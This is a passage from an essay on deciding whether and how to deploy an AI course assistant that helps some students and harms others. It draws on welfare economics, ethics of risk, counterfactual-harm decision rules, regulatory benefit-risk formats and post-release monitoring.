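|---|---|
| Release to everyone | Every kind of user gains by their own weights, and few individuals could be worse off |
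| Offer with informed choice | Users' weights differ, and users can tell whether the product suits them |
| Redesign | The loss comes from a feature the developer can change, as with the guardrailed tutor |
| Restrict | Something measurable beforehand predicts who loses, or some users are too young to choose |
| Withhold | Nearly every kind of user loses, or the evidence can't rule out a severe and permanent loss |

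### Comparing the options for the course assistant

Suppose that 65% of students, the even-handed ones, give equal credit to finishing only the project and keeping only the skill. The other 35%, the skill-first students, give 40 points more credit to the skill than to the project. If the assistant affects both groups in the same way, the AI arm leads by 5 points for even-handed students and trails by 5 for skill-first students, by the formula behind the tipping line.

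Release to all: 0.65 × 5 − 0.35 × 5 = +1.5

Each type chooses: 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 0 = +3.25

Withholding the assistant scores 0, so a university that looked only at the average would release it to everyone, even though a third of students could expect to do worse by their own standards.

Choice also reduces the number of people who end up worse off. If the assistant never causes anyone to lose a project and never teaches anyone the skill, between 7% and 20% of all students are worse off when everyone uses it, compared with 0% to 13% when only the even-handed students do.

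Redesign could do better still. Suppose, as before, that weekly exercises without the assistant raise the share of users who keep the skill from 50% to 65%, and that 80% still finish the project. Even-handed students, who credit each middle outcome at 50, gain 0.30 × 50 − 0.05 × 50 = 12.5 points. Skill-first students, who credit them at 30 and 70, gain 0.30 × 30 − 0.05 × 70 = 5.5 points. The average gain is about 10 points, and both kinds of student now benefit on average. These figures leave out the time the exercises take, and the university would need to test the new version because plausible guardrails sometimes fail.

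Restricting a deployment works when the evaluator can predict which people it will harm more than it helps. Puhan and colleagues describe how researchers at the US National Cancer Institute made this kind of prediction for tamoxifen, a drug that prevents breast cancer but can cause strokes, blood clots and cancer of the womb. The researchers estimated each outcome for women of different ages, races and levels of risk, and gave less weight to the less serious outcomes. Among 45-year-old women with a womb and a 4% risk of invasive breast cancer over five years, they estimated that the drug prevented a net 196 weighted events per 10,000 women. For some other women, including Black women in their fifties with the same cancer risk, the weighted harms outweighed the benefits.

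All these comparisons need a large trial. With 200 students in each arm, neither +5 nor −5 would be statistically distinguishable from zero. With 2,000 in each arm, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points.

### Harm repaid to the same person

If everyone uses the assistant, then for every 100 students, the even-handed ones gain 325 points in total and the skill-first ones lose 175. Economists have a well-known argument for calling this an improvement. In 1938 Roy Harrod discussed the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which benefited the community at the expense of landlords. He argued that one could say the gains exceeded the losses only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that this comparison was unnecessary, because a change is an improvement if the gainers could more than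 compensate the losers.

John Hicks developed the idea in the same year, and economists now call it the Kaldor–Hicks test. A change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers, even if they never do, so it can leave some people permanently worse off.

A student who both gains and loses is already compensated if the finished project is worth more to her than the skill she lost. A student who puts skill first and loses out while her classmates finish their projects gets nothing in return unless the university provides something, such as free tutoring.

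Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, explain why this difference matters morally. A parent has to move either to a city with good medical facilities or to a suburb with good schools and open spaces. The numbers show how well a child's life would go:

| | Healthy child | Disabled child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 |

Suppose first that the parent has two children, one healthy and one who will soon become disabled. Otsuka and Voorhoeve favour the city, although the suburb has the higher total. Now suppose there is only one child, who has a 50% chance of becoming disabled. The columns are then her two possible futures, and the suburb gives her slightly better prospects (an average of 50, against 49.5). Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parent may now choose the suburb, because whatever happens, the parent can truthfully tell her that it was the best choice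 for her given the information available. In the two-child case, the parent couldn't say this to the disabled child, because the suburb was never in his interest.

*Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, 2012) adds that a chance of gaining does not compensate a person who ends up losing, though it can still justify the choice. An even-handed student who loses the skill and gains nothing is in this position. The university can tell her that her prospects were better with the assistant, but it can't say this to a skill-first student whom it required to use the assistant, because the assistant made that student's prospects worse.

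Many prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, reject the argument and would choose the city in both cases. Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) defends prioritarians against Otsuka and Voorhoeve. *Competing Claims and the Separateness of Persons* (2022) argues that the objection to prioritarianism rests on intuitions about the worse off that are unrelated to whether lives are separate. Surveys generally find that people give much more weight to the worst-off when a choice affects several people than when it affects one, but researchers dispute how to interpret those surveys.

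*Prioritarianism*, a defence of the view, gives another reply that matters more for deployment. It accepts that the two cases differ but attributes the difference to autonomy. If that is right, a university can't justify a compulsory assistant just by pointing to a gain in the same student's life, because she never agreed to the trade. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would accept good prospects as a justification even for someone who couldn't agree. Offering the assistant and letting students make an informed choice satisfies both accounts, which is a strong reason to prefer it to compulsory use.

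### Later selves and large numbers

Otsuka and Voorhoeve made the child in their example a young teenager, and her disability purely physical, so that she would clearly be the same person in both futures. Some harms from AI may not meet that condition. A companion chatbot could affect how a boy of nine learns to make friends, and at thirty he might not feel that the fun he had with it makes up for that. There is no agreed formula for how much less a benefit makes up for a harm as the time between them grows. An evaluator can at least report when each benefit and harm occurs, rather than a single total in which a pleasant month offsets a harm that appears ten years later.

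When many people use a system, their interests also come into conflict again, even if everyone has good prospects. Suppose 10,000 even-handed students use the assistant. Each can expect to gain but has a 10% chance of ending up worse off, so about 1,000 will lose. Otsuka and Voorhoeve discuss a smaller version of this problem, in which a parent of two knows that exactly one child will become disabled but not which one. They argue that the child who will be worse off has a claim that we miss if we consider only each child's prospects.

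The university can act on that claim without knowing whom the assistant harmed. It could test everyone at the end of term and give a free refresher course to anyone who can't program alone. Some of those students would have lacked the skill anyway, but the course would help them too.

### Whether causing harm counts for more than failing to help

So far, a point lost has cancelled a point gained. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, develop decision rules that can give more weight to harms a treatment causes than to benefits it would have brought. They connect this to the medical principle "do no harm". For a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, and ignoring the cost of treatment, the rule is

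value of treating = *g* × share helped − *h* × share harmed

where *g* is the weight on helping someone and *h* the weight on harming someone. If the two are equal, only the average effect matters. If *h* is larger, the answer also depends on the share harmed, which a trial can usually only bound.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to right heart catheterization, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a tube into the artery leading to the lungs. Using data on 5,735 intensive-care patients, they estimated that the procedure raised the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points on average. With equal weights on benefit and harm, one version of their rule still selected patients with less than a 50% chance of surviving two months, unless they had asked not to be resuscitated. As the weight on harm rose towards twice that on benefit, the rule selected fewer patients and eventually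 none.

Counting losses double could also reverse the verdict on the course assistant. Under the two assumptions about projects and skill, between 0% and 20% of even-handed students end up worse off. With credits of 50 and 50, each student who ends up worse off loses 50 points, either by going from both outcomes to only the project or from only the skill to neither. Counting these losses double reduces the 5-point lead by 50 times the share of students worse off. The lead stays at 5 points if no students are worse off, disappears if 10% are, and becomes a 5-point deficit if 20% are.

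*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows how a rule that weights deaths caused by a decision more heavily than deaths prevented can go wrong. Someone who has to play Russian roulette can swap a gun that kills with probability 1/6 for one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the swap saves her with probability 6/42 and kills her with probability 5/42. If a death caused by the swap counts double, the swap scores 6/42 − 10/42 = −4/42, so the rule favors keeping the deadlier gun.

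Gelman and Mikhaeil do accept extra weight on harm in some cases. In another example, one antidote to a deadly snakebite fails in the one-sixth of people with a certain genetic condition, and a second fails in the one-seventh with an unrelated condition. The odds match those of the guns, but switching to the second antidote kills particular people whom the first would have saved. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose averaging out pure chance for each person before weighing harm against benefit. For the course assistant, a skill lost through a lasting habit of copying answers could then get extra weight, but a failed test caused by an unlucky choice of questions would not.

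In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the original rule against the charge of incoherence by proving that it satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice if people's preferences cover what would have happened as well as what did. They also apply the odds from the two-gun example to a judge's decision about bail. About 86% of arrestees would avoid rearrest under cash bail, compared with 83% if released without it. If each arrestee's outcome under bail is independent of their outcome without it, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of arrestees and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably care more about the rearrests that bail causes.

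The proof shows that the rule is consistent, but a consistent rule can still lead to bad decisions, as it does in the gun example. The bail example is also less decisive than it looks, because a judge could express much of the same reluctance by counting bail itself as a harm, without estimating who would have been rearrested otherwise.

Like pairwise comparisons, choosing whichever option harms fewer people can lead in a circle when there are three options. *Counterfactual Harm* shows this with invented figures for latent tuberculosis:

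| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 cured with side effects, 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 cured without side effects, 5/6 develop a less resistant form |

At least half the patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. These comparisons form a circle because counting the patients who do better gives avoiding death and avoiding nausea equal weight.

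Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether every such case should count as harm. If two treatments have the same average results, a doctor who prescribes either can be following accepted standards of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. They instead define a treatment as harmful if its expected results are worse than the other treatment's for people with the same relevant known characteristics.

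Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller objected that this definition can miss real harm. In their invented example, a drug lowers deaths among men by 28 percentage points on average, but adding data on men who chose whether to take it shows that it kills 21% of men. In their *Rejoinder*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) split the men by what they would have chosen. The drug lowers deaths by 70 points among those who would have taken it and raises them by 70 points among those who wouldn't. They prove that whenever such combined data establish harm to individuals, one of these two groups does worse on average. An evaluator should therefore ask participants before the lottery whether they would choose the product.

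Even when an evaluation detects a harm, the two sides can disagree about what to do because they may weigh it differently. Giving the harm extra weight is hard to justify from the student's own point of view, since her credits already reflect how much she would mind losing the skill. It is easier to justify as a limit on what a university may impose on people who haven't agreed. The evaluator should use the users' own credits and, if users can't choose for themselves, also report how a heavier weight on harm would change the result.

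### Informed choice when the loss comes later

The Turkish students who practised with GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less, so the university can't expect users to discover this kind of loss themselves. It has to tell them, preferably using counts out of 100 students, which are easy to picture.

Results for similar students are more useful still. Suppose, as before, that half the students are experienced programmers, whose chance of keeping the skill falls from 95% to 50%, and half are beginners, whose chance rises from 45% to 50%. If both groups finish 30 points more projects and have the same mix of priorities, the average effects are:

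| | Even-handed | Skill-first |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | −7.5 | −22.5 |
| Beginners | +17.5 | +12.5 |

Students who see this table and use it to decide gain 7.9 points on average, more than twice the 3.25 they gain when they know only the overall results. The university gets the benefit of restricting the assistant to beginners without forbidding anyone to use it.

Some students will choose badly anyway. If half the skill-first students in the original example take the assistant, the average falls from 3.25 to about 2.4. If a frightening warning makes half the even-handed students refuse it, the average falls to about 1.6. The information therefore has to be balanced as well as prominent.

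A student should choose whether to use the assistant at the start of term, rather than on the night before a deadline, and choose again a few weeks later, after a short unaided test. By then she has evidence about her own skill and can still change her decision. She also needs a realistic alternative, because her consent means little if teachers set deadlines that only students with the assistant can meet.

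### How regulators set out benefits and risks

Medical regulators have standard formats for this kind of decision. The FDA's benefit-risk framework for drugs is a table with four rows, covering the disease, the existing treatments, the benefits, and the risks and how to manage them. For each row, reviewers record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. The European Medicines Agency's effects table is more numerical. It lists the most important favourable and unfavourable effects, with the result in each group and the uncertainties. For the course assistant, it might look like this:

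| Effect | With assistant | Without | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the project | 80% | 50% | One course, one term |
| Can program alone | 50% | 70% | Skill may recover with practice |
| Finished the project but can't program alone | 35% | 10% | Doesn't show that the assistant caused both |

The added last row shows how often the gain and the loss occur in the same person. Reviewers also need to explain how they weighed the rows. Puhan and colleagues argue that without a quantitative method, nobody can check how a regulator weighted different outcomes. Yet only 4 of the 16 methods they reviewed included a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval.

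Neither format prevents a regulator from asking for evidence on gains and losses in the same patients. The developer of a health app should find out before the trial whether its regulator wants this evidence, because nobody can reconstruct it later if the trial measured gains and losses in different people. Many AI products are not medical devices, so they don't go through this kind of review. The European Union's AI Act includes duties to manage risks and monitor products after release, but the strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these systems include ones that grade or admit students, so an assistant that only helps with coursework would probably not count as high-risk.

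### Monitoring after release

A trial lasts a term or two, but the product may stay in use for years and change with every update. To keep measuring its effect, the university can use a randomised holdout, a small group chosen by lottery to get the product later than everyone else. Suppose 4,000 students ask for the assistant and 200 have to wait until the next term. Comparing the two groups' unaided skills would give a margin of error of about 6.5 points, small enough to detect an increase in the loss from 20 points to 30.

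The lottery should include only students who asked for the assistant, so that the two groups are alike. The 200 who wait give up an expected benefit, which is easier to justify if the wait is short and they know about it in advance. Some will use another chatbot in the meantime, so the comparison measures only what this assistant adds beyond the alternatives.

Scheduled breaks let users see how well they do without the assistant. For one week each term, the school switches it off and gives everyone a short test, so each student has an unaided score to consider when she next decides whether to use it. The holdout group should take the same test that week for comparison. A sudden break from a companion chatbot could distress people who rely on it, so they should get notice and be able to postpone the break.

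The university should also set its stopping rules before release, while it doesn't yet know which results would be convenient. Each rule needs a measure, a threshold, a date for each check and an action. For students with credits of 50 and 50, the assistant stops being worthwhile when the percentage-point loss in skill equals the gain in finished projects. So one rule could be to switch to hints if, at the end of any term, the loss is significantly larger than the gain.

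Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each term's check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and uses a new group of students, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten terms is 40%. Lowering the chance per check to 0.5% reduces this to about 5%, but also makes a real harm harder to detect. The right threshold depends on the action. Switching to hints takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so the university can do it on fairly weak evidence and require stronger evidence before withdrawing the assistant. Someone other than the developer should make the decision, since a company selling a product will usually prefer to wait for another term of data.
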